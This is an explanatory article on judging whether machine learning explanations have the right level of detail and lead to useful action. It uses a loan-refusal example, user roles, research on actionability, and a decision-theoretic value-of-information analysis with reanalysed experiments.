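# Granularity and actionability of model explanations: how to judge whether an explanation is useful to the person who must act on it

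## What a model explanation contains and who has to act on it

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into an output using a rule that no person wrote and that a training procedure fitted to past data. In a large model, the rule consists of millions of numbers, and even the engineers who trained the model often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. An explanation is any statement, picture or list that helps people understand what the model did or how it behaves in general. The research field that produces explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many authors use the two names interchangeably.

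People usually want an explanation because they have something to do. A borrower who was refused a loan still needs the money, and a doctor shown an automated diagnosis has to decide whether to believe it. An accurate explanation may not help either of them if it leaves out the useful part, surrounds it with too much detail, or points to something nobody can change. Researchers in computer science, psychology and law have proposed criteria for judging whether an explanation has the right level of detail and supports action, and they have tested some of these criteria on people.

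### One refusal, explained in six ways

A lender uses a model that combines an applicant's income, number of open debts and length of credit history into a score. The lender refuses anyone whose score is below a cut-off, unless a loan officer overrules the refusal. One applicant has a fair income, several open debts and a short credit history. Her score is just under the cut-off, and the lender turns her down.

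The lender could tell her many true things. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a data science team at a large financial institution reduced the choice to four questions. Which features (inputs) matter most in general? Which of them drove this decision? What minimal change in them would alter it? Do similar inputs get the same decision? The team drew some of these questions from the IBM software toolkit that the paper describes, so the list is weak evidence of what people want to know. The questions still lead to four common forms of explanation, and a written rationale and a list of internal components bring the total to six.

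A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. The applicant's attribution would show a large negative number for her open debts, a smaller negative number for her credit history and a positive number for her income. She could see what counted against her, but not how many debts she would have to clear.

A counterfactual explanation fills that gap by stating a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, with two fewer open debts and everything else the same, she would have got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions, with the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan at £45,000. They favoured it because it describes how the output depends on facts in the applicant's life without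 describing the model's internal state, which a layperson could hardly follow. One refusal normally has several counterfactuals. A higher income might also have got the applicant with the open debts her loan, and Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, since some facts are harder to alter than others. A change that would reverse the decision and that the affected person can really make is called recourse.

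The lender could also show her a past refusal of an applicant with similar income, debts and history. This may not help her much, but it helps a loan officer check that the model treats similar applicants alike.

A summary of the whole model doesn't cover her own application. It might rank open debts as the most important factor, followed by income and then length of credit history. Some models are small enough to show in full. The IBM team built one with just two rules, each with three conditions, for a lending competition held by FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score. It predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

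A language model, which is trained to produce text, could write her a free-text rationale, in this case a courteous paragraph saying that her existing commitments leave little room for further borrowing. It would probably be the most pleasant of the six to read, but a different program computed the score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that when developers train a text generator on explanations written by people, nothing guarantees that its text matches what the original model did.

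The last form of explanation is a list of internal components. A three-input score has almost none, so suppose the lender instead used a large neural network that took in full bank statements. An engineer could then record which parts of the network were active on this application. Today these parts are often sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the network's internal activity. Engineers find them by training a second network to represent that activity with few active units. "Feature" here does not mean an input to the model. The list might have hundreds of entries, with one active on overdraft fees, another on round sums, and many on patterns that no one has managed to name.

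The attribution, the counterfactual, the past case and the rationale each explain one output, so researchers call them local. The summary is global because it covers the whole model, and a list of components can be either local or global. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of a local question and suggest that global explanations suit people looking for bias or scientific patterns. An explanation can also have a scope between these two and cover a cohort, such as all applicants under 25. Readers can easily mistake one scope for another, for example by assuming that because debts led to one rejection, they also led to the next.

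### Granularity, actionability and faithfulness

Granularity is how finely an explanation divides what it describes. It depends on the size of the units and how many of them the explanation shows. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the units "cognitive chunks" and treat their form and their number as separate factors. In the loan case, the lender could split "open debts" into individual debts, each with its balance and date, or merge all three inputs into a single "creditworthiness". Whatever size it chooses, it can show every unit or only the one that counted most. The number of units alone is a poor measure of detail, because a past case is one unit but contains three values.

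Some units of an explanation are raw inputs, such as a single pixel or bank transaction, while others are concepts, meaning that people have a word for them, such as "striped" or "late payments". What counts as a concept depends on the reader's expertise. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, a clinician already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions and can take them in as one unit.

Actionability is the degree to which an explanation lets its user choose and carry out an action they would not otherwise have taken. The last few words matter: if the applicant had already planned to pay off two debts, a letter that advises her to do so has added nothing. (Some authors use the word more narrowly, for changes that an affected person can make.)

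Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and criticize many papers for conflating the two. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so no method would meet a strict standard.

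An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. A full list of the large network's active components may be correct in every entry and still be useless to the applicant, because the units are too fine and have no names she knows. Professionals have the same problem. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who needs to know whether an automated diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features but learns only which pixels activate. It adds that a developer looking for a fault gets little help from being told that "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

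Now suppose that the language model's rationale gives her frequent changes of address as the reason. She can understand this and act on it, so she cancels a planned move and applies again the next month. She gets the same refusal, because address was never among the model's inputs. A false explanation can still help its user, however. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as important when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the marked punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the marks would reflect the model's reasoning. Better decisions by users therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

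The lender might instead tell her that her credit history is too short. This is true and clear, but all she can do about it is wait. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant is told that her credit score was too low but not what to do next. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) compares two reasons a bank might give a customer, and notes that she can act on one based on her number of active loans but not on one based on her age. Actionability also depends on who is reading the explanation. An auditor who learns that short credit histories lower scores has good reason to check how the model treats young applicants, who cannot have long ones.

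### Four kinds of model user

A model user is anyone who must act on a model's output or on an explanation of it. The loan case has four kinds.

| Model user | In the loan case | A typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The refused applicant | Pays off a debt and applies again |
| Advised decision-maker | The loan officer who sees the score | Follows the score or overrules it |
| Developer | The engineer who maintains the model | Corrects faulty training data |
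| Auditor | The regulator or the lender's compliance staff | Approves the model or demands a change |

The loan officer's task is harder than it looks in the table, because the lender wants appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An officer who always followed the score, or always ignored it, would not need an explanation.

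Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, tried to match people in a bank to forms of explanation. They chose similar past cases for the loan officer, a contrastive explanation (similar to a counterfactual) for the applicant, and a simpler model that imitates the original for an executive who wants assurance about the model as a whole. These pairings are sensible guesses from an imagined scenario, so they do not show what a real loan officer would do with a similar past case.

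A designer who relies on job titles can also misjudge who acts on an explanation. In the loan scenario of *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), the employee who talks to the applicant only passes on the decision, because more senior staff have set the logic behind it. An explanation that would persuade a reasonable person to make an exception doesn't help an employee who has no power to make one.

### Where the concern comes from

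Researchers mostly did not test their explanations on the people who were supposed to use them. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed in 2017 that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argued that most work relied on the researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay reader can use.

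Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, could confirm a test with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. The true share is almost certainly higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and their search terms did not include "user study". An earlier review that they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found tests with users in one in five, which still leaves most methods without evidence that people could use them.

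Miller proposed starting from how people explain things to each other, and surveyed more than 250 social science publications on the subject. He found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a list that may be enormous. One story that psychologists have used in experiments describes a fatal car accident in a few paragraphs, yet it contains over 20 events and 30 causes.

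Contrast is the main guide to choosing which causes to include. Someone who asks why a thing happened nearly always means why it happened rather than something else, so a good answer gives the difference between the two cases. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to mention eight legs instead of six, without describing eyes or wings. People also prefer abnormal causes. They explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle by its faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. They focus more on recent events than distant ones, and more on events that somebody controlled. In one experiment, participants read about a man who came home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later died. Three events outside his control had delayed him, as had his own decision to stop at a bar. When asked which event they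 would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

On this account, the applicant will find the debt she took on last month a more natural reason than her short credit history, even if both lowered her score by the same number of points. Sokol and Flach similarly conclude that a borrower with three loans, who must repay any one of them before getting another, will see the latest loan as the reason. The experiments dealt mostly with accidents and other everyday events, so applying them to model outputs is an argument by analogy, though a reasonable one. Miller himself notes that an explainer may care more about persuasion than about the true cause. A lender that reports only the cause people find natural may leave out the one that lowered the score most.

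Research on the insides of neural networks later drew the same complaint. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who objected that they were not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues, who drew on the workshop's discussions, want the field to judge its findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research, though they concede that successful examples are still a small part of the literature. David Bau argued in 2025 that curiosity should drive research instead, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this for exploratory work but still want researchers to keep track of what their findings enable.

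## Naming the user, the decision and the action

Whether an explanation is too coarse or too fine depends on what its user will do with it. The first step in judging one is therefore to write down who will act on it, what decision they face and what actions they can take. This takes a few minutes, but many people appear to skip it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of the explanations, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Thirteen (38.2%) could not fit the explanations into their workflow. Asked how they had chosen a method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous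 research behind it. Yet 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped significantly or moderately, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 who could not check their quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues give two reasons to discount the positive answers. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and earlier research had found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood.

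The research literature has a similar gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. It found a new method in 77% of them and a formal definition of the explanation's goal in 11%. (The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked, so these figures are approximate.)

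They also complain that most methods don't specify who may change what. A developer can retrain a model, but a doctor who wants it to obey a safety rule may have no authority to retrain it, and so can't act on a finding about the training data. The listed action must be one the user is allowed to take, and it must be new. A heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion adds little if the radiologist had already found it and still has to work out what to do next.

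### What counts as an action

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model lead people to act towards some goal outside interpretability in ways they otherwise would not have. They wrote the definition for research papers, but it fits a single explanation equally well. It excludes the common case of using one explanation method to improve another.

They rate such work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for carrying the action out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to systematic measurement. A paper that sets out an exact plan nobody has tried would rate high on concreteness and low on validation.

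One line of research includes work at both ends of the concreteness and validation scales. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory, in which patterns in the text call up stored content. Orgad and colleagues rated this work low on both scales because it recommended no specific action. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used the idea to correct individual facts in a model by editing its weights, and tested the result, which puts their work high on both. In the loan case, "improve your finances" would be low on concreteness and "pay off two debts and apply again" would be high. To validate the more concrete advice, the lender would have to check that applicants who followed it then got their loans.

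Orgad and colleagues match five audiences to actions and to the kind of output each needs:

| Audience | Example of an action | Output needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data, remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
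| Domain experts | Check the reasoning, refine a workflow | Explanations in terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A general rationale in everyday terms, controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The table has no row for an applicant who has been refused. The closest row is for the end user, who can trust or override an output, but neither option would help the applicant, who has no power over the decision. Orgad and colleagues leave the study of changes that would reverse a decision to a neighbouring field, which they call actionable explainability.

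They also give researchers a checklist of six points:

1. Define a specific problem to solve.
2. Identify the audience.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effect.
5. Test it on large models and real data.
6. Judge success by practical measures, such as whether the method does better than simpler ones, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact and gives its audience something useful.

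*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the paper, illustrates the first point. Researchers could ask why a model invents answers to medical questions and whether knowing the reason would help them reduce the number of invented answers, instead of announcing that they will analyse attention patterns (which parts of a text a model draws on). The first three points need no experiments, so it is more surprising that reviewers faulted so many papers at the 2025 workshop on this subject.

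### What doctors and teachers said they would do

The table of audiences records what researchers think other people need. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports what nine doctors and five teachers said they needed, in interviews that averaged 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system's recommendations to choose drug dosages for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses of different levels. Each participant looked at a mock screen with realistic buttons that did nothing, and described aloud what they would want to know and what they would do with it. The researchers derived 12 categories of information and 60 types of action from 737 quotations.

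Thirteen of these types are actions within the system, such as correcting a record or requesting more information. Another 17 take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or consulting another teacher. The remaining 30, which Mansi and colleagues call mental state actions, include noticing an option, comparing the system's output with one's own knowledge and deciding whether to use the system at all. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said they would trust the application more, but acknowledged that this was "not an active verb".

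Changes of mind were by far the most common result, with 2,190 labels, compared with 200 for actions within the system and 270 for actions outside it. The first count is about 11 times the second and 8 times the third, though the paper describes it as almost ten times the others. More importantly, the researchers attached these labels to quotations, averaging three or four per quotation, so the counts don't measure how many actions people took.

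Changes of mind came out so far ahead for several reasons. A single visible act follows many mental ones, as when a doctor interprets test results, thinks of alternatives and rules some out before writing one prescription. The method also favoured thoughts, since the participants were thinking aloud in front of buttons that did not work. Some of the mental labels, such as understanding the data behind the system, raised the count further because they fit almost any remark about information. The groups are also not clearly separated, because one of the "external" actions is defined as altering one's own mental or physical state.

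Mansi and colleagues are right that a designer who counts only clicks and phone calls will miss much of what an explanation does. But their mental actions include both changing a planned course of action and getting frustrated with the system, and only the first makes an explanation actionable. Greater trust alone doesn't help the patient if the model has recommended the wrong dose.

The 12 categories of information fall into four themes:

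| Theme | Categories | Something a participant wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model exposure | The case's own variables, outcomes with other inputs | Which drugs suit this patient's glucose level and age |
| Model creation | Technical specification, makers' assumptions, data sources | Whether the data came from one hospital or the whole country |
| User environment | Outside references, people's qualifications, other users' experiences, relationships with other users | Whether a trainee or a pain specialist had rejected the recommendation |
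| User accountability | Ways to get support, consequences for the user, consequences for others | What the drug would cost the patient |

Seven of the 12 categories, those in the last two themes, are mostly about things outside the model. Of these, participants most often mentioned outside references, such as medical guidelines, research papers and state teaching standards. This makes sense for people who have to answer for the decision. A doctor needs to know whether a recommended dose agrees with guidelines the profession already trusts, and whether it conflicts with what a colleague has prescribed. An account of the model's internal workings can't answer either question. Facts about the model mattered when participants could connect them to a consequence. One teacher, who wasn't sure what "accuracy" meant, reasoned that 95% was probably good and then asked what would happen to the other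 5%.

Some of the demand for outside references may have arisen because the mock screen offered them. It included a search bar linked to papers, standards and local information, and many participants relied on it heavily. Participants also treated the model, its explanations and the rest of the software as one thing. If a user complains that "the system" does not fit their work, the developer should find out which part they mean before changing the model.

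Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these needs are among doctors or teachers, especially since recruitment began with the researchers' own contacts and all five teachers taught computer science. The participants made no real decisions, so the catalog records what information they expect to use, but not whether it would improve their choices. All 14 were advised decision-makers, and none were patients, students, developers or auditors.

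The catalog is still useful as a list of candidates. Mansi and colleagues suggest that designers name the action they expect each piece of information to prompt and then watch whether users take it. In their example, the designers of a risk score for child welfare workers expect it to change which cases the workers investigate. The workers might instead want to discuss a case with a colleague, and would then need something they could share.

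### One model, three explanations

The loan case shows how much depends on these entries. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 60 points and the refused applicant scored 56. Each open debt subtracts two points, and each year of credit history adds one.

The applicant has to decide what to do before she applies again. Paying off two debts would bring her score up to the cut-off of 60, whereas waiting for her credit history to lengthen would take four years. She needs to know how many debts to pay off, how soon the lender's records will show that she has paid, and whether the cut-off will still be 60 by then. No explanation of the model contains the last two.

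The loan officer has to decide today whether to follow the score or overrule it. Knowing that two fewer debts would have changed the result doesn't help the officer, because it has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay. The officer needs signs that the score is wrong about her. If she closed two accounts last week and the lender's data is a month old, a dated list of the inputs would immediately show that the score missed the change. The repayment records of similar applicants whom the lender accepted would also help.

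The auditor has to approve the model or demand a change, and a single refusal is hardly relevant to that decision. The score gives one point for each year of credit history, so a 20-year-old with two years starts ten points behind a 30-year-old with twelve. The auditor needs refusal rates by age group, and an estimate of how those rates and the model's accuracy would change if the lender dropped credit history from the score.

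| User | Decision | Possible actions | Information needed | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | What to do before applying again | Pay off debts, wait, try another lender | The smallest change she can make that is enough, and how long it takes to count | A counterfactual limited to things she can change |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow the score | Refuse, or approve as an exception | Errors or gaps in this applicant's data, and how similar applicants repaid | Dated inputs and similar past cases |
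| Auditor | Whether the model may stay in use | Approve it, or require a change | Effects on whole groups, with and without a given input | A summary of the model by age group |

All three explanations are faithful to the same small model, but none would suit either of the other users. The auditor's summary might give the applicant grounds for a complaint, but she could not work out from it how many debts to pay off. Her counterfactual would give the auditor only one data point near the cut-off. The explanations differ in scope and units because they serve different decisions. A designer who starts with whichever method is easiest to install chooses the scope and units without considering the decision. One can also attach scores and probabilities to each row and calculate how much an explanation could improve the decision.

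### A rival definition without a decision

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use "actionable" in a different sense. They argue that the definition of interpretability must be actionable, meaning that a developer can derive design rules and tests from it. They find existing definitions too informal for this and argue that a usable one must consist of symmetries, of which they propose four. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some chosen structure unchanged, as rotating a circle leaves its shape unchanged.

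The first, inference equivariance, is a precise version of the idea that people understand a model if they can predict its output. Take a tiny loan model with two inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has many open debts, and whether her credit history is short. There are two ways to get from the code (1, 1) to a decision in plain words. One is to run the model and translate its output into "refused". The other is to translate the input into "many debts, short history" and ask the applicant what the model will decide. The model has the symmetry for her if both routes lead to the same answer for every possible input. Leaving out probabilities, the condition is

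τ_Y(f(x)) = h(τ_X(x)) for every input x,

where f is the model, h is the user's mental picture of it, and τ_X and τ_Y translate inputs and outputs into the user's terms.

Two yes-or-no inputs give four cases to check. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels gives 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too many to check, though not more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, as the paper claims. The other three symmetries are meant to make the test manageable and its result meaningful. The model should keep only the input information that matters for its output, its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and its rule should be of a kind the user can reason with.

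The last condition makes the result depend on the user. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can only add up weighted inputs cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who knows a wider range of rules can. The conditions also guide design. A concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named and then uses only those to compute its output, satisfies the condition on meaning by construction. Feature attributions fail the condition on information because they use the original inputs and do not guarantee a shorter description that keeps everything relevant.

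This can give a developer more direct guidance than Orgad and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't specify a decision. A lender could score people by age and place of birth, using a rule so simple that everyone could predict its results. The model might pass all four tests, yet a refused applicant could change neither of the factors it uses. Barbiero and colleagues hold that actionability in the usual sense follows from the counterfactuals that such a model supports, but the applicant can't act on a counterfactual about her place of birth.

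*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability should adopt the language of causal inference, raises two other objections. First, Barbiero and colleagues do not spell out how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure in existing methods. If the applicant mispredicts one of the four cases, it is unclear what will go wrong or for whom. Second, favouring symmetries that humans can interpret risks a streetlight effect. A model may rely on some structure that people have no word for, and researchers who look only for human concepts can miss it even when it changes the model's behaviour. The second objection matters most for developers and auditors, because a fault need not correspond to a named concept.

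Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered the first objection in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They derive three symmetries from assumptions about the user and turn each into a constraint that also measures how badly a model violates that symmetry. For example, if enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's rating of its size, the model's score for size must rise too. Measuring violations makes them easier to study, but someone would still have to show that users make more mistakes with models that violate the symmetries more.

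### Whether actionability is the right goal

Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability work should aim at practical results at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 blog post, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for choosing tasks on which success would mean progress towards a real goal. Nanda gave two reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The first is that researchers fool themselves very easily, and an objective task helps them find out whether an insight is true. The second is that a true insight may still be useless, so the task should also stand in for something that matters.

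The organisers of a workshop asked David Bau for his opinion of Nanda's post. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), compares interpretability today to a transformation that the Venetian glassmakers of Murano went through in the 17th century. A reader of Nanda's post made Bau's point about unpredictability more provocatively, asking people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee how their discoveries would change the world. But this argument takes its examples from the successes, so it doesn't show how much curiosity-driven work led nowhere.

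Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work as long as the field keeps track of what it makes possible. They add that practical tests also help check whether a finding is true, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the method that produced it. Their example of the language model's memory partly supports both views. Anyone who had judged the 2021 paper by the actions it proposed would have rated it poorly, which supports Bau. But the paper became useful once other researchers picked a specific action and tested it, which is what Orgad and colleagues want more people to do.

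Joshi and colleagues warn pragmatists that success on a stand-in task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the task but fail at the goal. They cite detectors built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. To predict when a method will stop working, a researcher needs some understanding of why it works.

The dispute is only about how researchers should spend their time. Nanda leaves room for curiosity-driven work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that promise to be useful to someone, exempting research that aims to understand how models work. A lender that sends a refused applicant an explanation has made that promise, so it can't use the value of curiosity-driven research to defend an explanation she can't use.

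## Estimating how much an explanation could improve a decision

A lender can specify the user, the decision and the possible actions and still build an explanation that could not have helped. It can often find this out in advance by also specifying scores and probabilities. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) treats an explanation as information and values it by how much it could raise the expected score on a specified decision.

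Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that recent calls for practical research, including the checklist by Orgad and colleagues, leave out this estimate. A researcher can follow the checklist, pick a concrete task and measure how well people do, without knowing how well anyone could have done. If the results are poor, the explanation may have failed, or the task may have been one where no explanation could improve the results.

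### Scores and probabilities

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, a decision problem consists of the actions someone can take, the unknown state of the world, a score for each pairing of action and state, and the information the person sees before choosing. It also includes probabilities for how often each piece of information goes with each state. For the loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse, and the unknown state is whether the applicant would repay.

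Suppose the lender's records divide applicants into three groups:

| Group | Share of applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 80% |

Overall, 30% of applicants default. Approving an applicant who would repay or refusing one who would default scores 1, and any other decision scores 0.

An officer who knows these rates but nothing about the individual applicant can do no better than approve everyone, for an average score of 0.70. An officer who also learns each applicant's group should approve A and B and refuse C. Group A then contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, B contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and C contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which makes 0.82. The difference of 0.12 is the value of information, meaning the gain in expected score that an ideal decision-maker gets from seeing the group. In general,

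value of information = R_X − R_0,

where R_0 = max_a E[u(a, s)] and R_X = E_x[max_a E[u(a, s) | x]].

Here a is the action, s the state, u the score, x the information about the case, and E an average. R_0 and R_X differ in the order of the two operations. In R_0 the officer picks one action for everybody, and in R_X the officer picks the best action for each case after seeing it.

A coarser report would be just as useful here. If it showed only whether an applicant was in group C, the officer would refuse group C, approve everyone else and score 0.82 again. Telling A from B doesn't raise the score, because the officer approves both.

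But lenders usually lose more on a bad loan than they earn on a good one. Suppose approving a repayer scores 1, approving a defaulter scores −4, and refusing anyone scores 0. If the chance of default is p, approval scores (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average, so it is better than refusal only when p is below 20%. Without information about the case, the officer should now refuse everyone and score 0. With the full report, the officer approves only A, who make up half the applicants and score 0.5 on average, so the score across all applicants is 0.25. With the report that shows only C, the remaining applicants, A and B together, default 17.5% of the time. Approving them all is still better than refusing them all, but the losses on B reduce the score to 0.10.

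There is another two-way report, which shows only whether an applicant is in group A:

| What the officer sees | Best score if each correct call scores 1 | Best score if a default costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | 0.70 | 0 |
| C or not C | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A or not A | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| A, B or C | 0.82 | 0.25 |

The two coarse reports have the same number of units, but each is perfect under one way of scoring and poor or worthless under the other. When each correct call scores 1, the officer should switch from approving to refusing at a default rate of 50%, which falls between B and C. When defaults cost 4, the switch comes at 20%, between A and B. Merging cases makes an explanation too coarse only when the cases call for different actions.

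The calculation can't show that an explanation is too detailed, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who ignores irrelevant detail and never does worse for having it. It leaves out the effort a real person spends reading that detail.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations

The officer in this example saw only the report. Real loan officers usually also see the application and the model's output, which greatly changes the answer.

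Most explanation methods are fixed calculations. They take the applicant's data x and the model's output ŷ and produce an explanation z, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual. Someone who already has x and ŷ could in principle work out z without help. Seeing it therefore cannot change the probability that an ideal reasoner gives to default:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ).

With the same probabilities, the reasoner picks the same action and gets the same score, so the explanation adds exactly zero to the score. Guo and colleagues prove this using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal cannot make it more informative. Random noise in the explanation doesn't help either, because it is unrelated to whether the applicant will repay.

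The ideal reasoner in this proof knows how often every possible application ends in default and can draw any conclusion from it instantly. No loan officer can do this, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which people fall short. Some miss information in the case because they skim a long file or don't know what to look for, and an explanation can point them to the entries that matter. Others judge the case correctly but choose badly. An explanation can help them tell whether the model's advice is right this time by letting them compare the inputs the model relied on with their own idea of what leads to default.

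Neither route works for someone who knows nothing about how applications relate to repayment. That person needs direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the model is right. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations.

The proof applies only to users who see everything the explanation was calculated from. If the officer sees the score but not the file, an attribution that lists a missed payment is new information, even to an ideal reasoner.

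When users see the whole case, changing the explanation method does not change the best possible score. Hullman describes this maximum as a property of the task. If an ideal reasoner gains little from studying individual cases, an experiment on that task will probably show no benefit from any explanation it tests.

### Three values and the order in which to measure them

Guo and colleagues define three values, which differ in whom they credit with using the information.

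The theoretic value, R_X − R_0, is the most an ideal reasoner could gain from the details of the case. Someone who already knows the overall rates cannot raise their score by more than this through better use of those details. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much of this gain an ideal reasoner could get from each explanation alone, as in the loan table.

The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. Researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation, give them to the ideal reasoner as evidence, and calculate how much the details of the case would add. Suppose the loan officer already refuses group C and approves everyone else. If a default costs 4, the reasoner can get 0.10 using the officer's decisions and 0.25 using the groups, leaving 0.15 to gain. If each correct call scores 1, the officer's decisions already reach 0.82 and there is nothing left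 to gain.

The behavioral value of an explanation is how much it changes the average score of real people. To measure it, researchers randomly assign some participants to see the explanation, then subtract the average score of those who didn't see it from the average score of those who did. If officers scored 0.10 without the group report and 0.16 with it, its behavioral value would be 0.06, or 40% of the 0.15 available. The value can be negative, since an explanation can make people's decisions worse.

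Hullman recommends measuring the values in this order and stopping if either of the first two is small. The theoretic value can be estimated from data alone, and the human-complementary value requires some people's decisions but no finished explanation. An experiment is worth running only if neither value is small. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a model's advice in the same way and likewise warns that people may misread the advice or give it too much or too little weight.

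### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the three values to two well-known experiments with opposite results.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the experiment in which explanations seemed to help. People tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid workers. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The model was right 87% of the time, and showing people its prediction alone raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Showing the prediction with a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model raised accuracy to 72.5%, and showing it with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised accuracy to 69.7%.

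The reanalysis gives these behavioral values, measured against the model's verdict alone:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random heatmap shaded words chosen by chance, so it contained no information about the model's reasoning, yet it gave people more than two thirds of the benefit of the real one. This is probably because the model was so much more accurate than the participants that anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would raise their accuracy. Lai and Tan found that random heatmaps did make people follow the model more, though real ones had a stronger effect (73.4% of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones). Telling people that the model was about 87% accurate, with no explanation, brought their accuracy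 to 74.6%, slightly higher than with the real heatmap. So a behavioral value of 0.10 shows that people's decisions improved, but not that they understood or used the heatmap's content.

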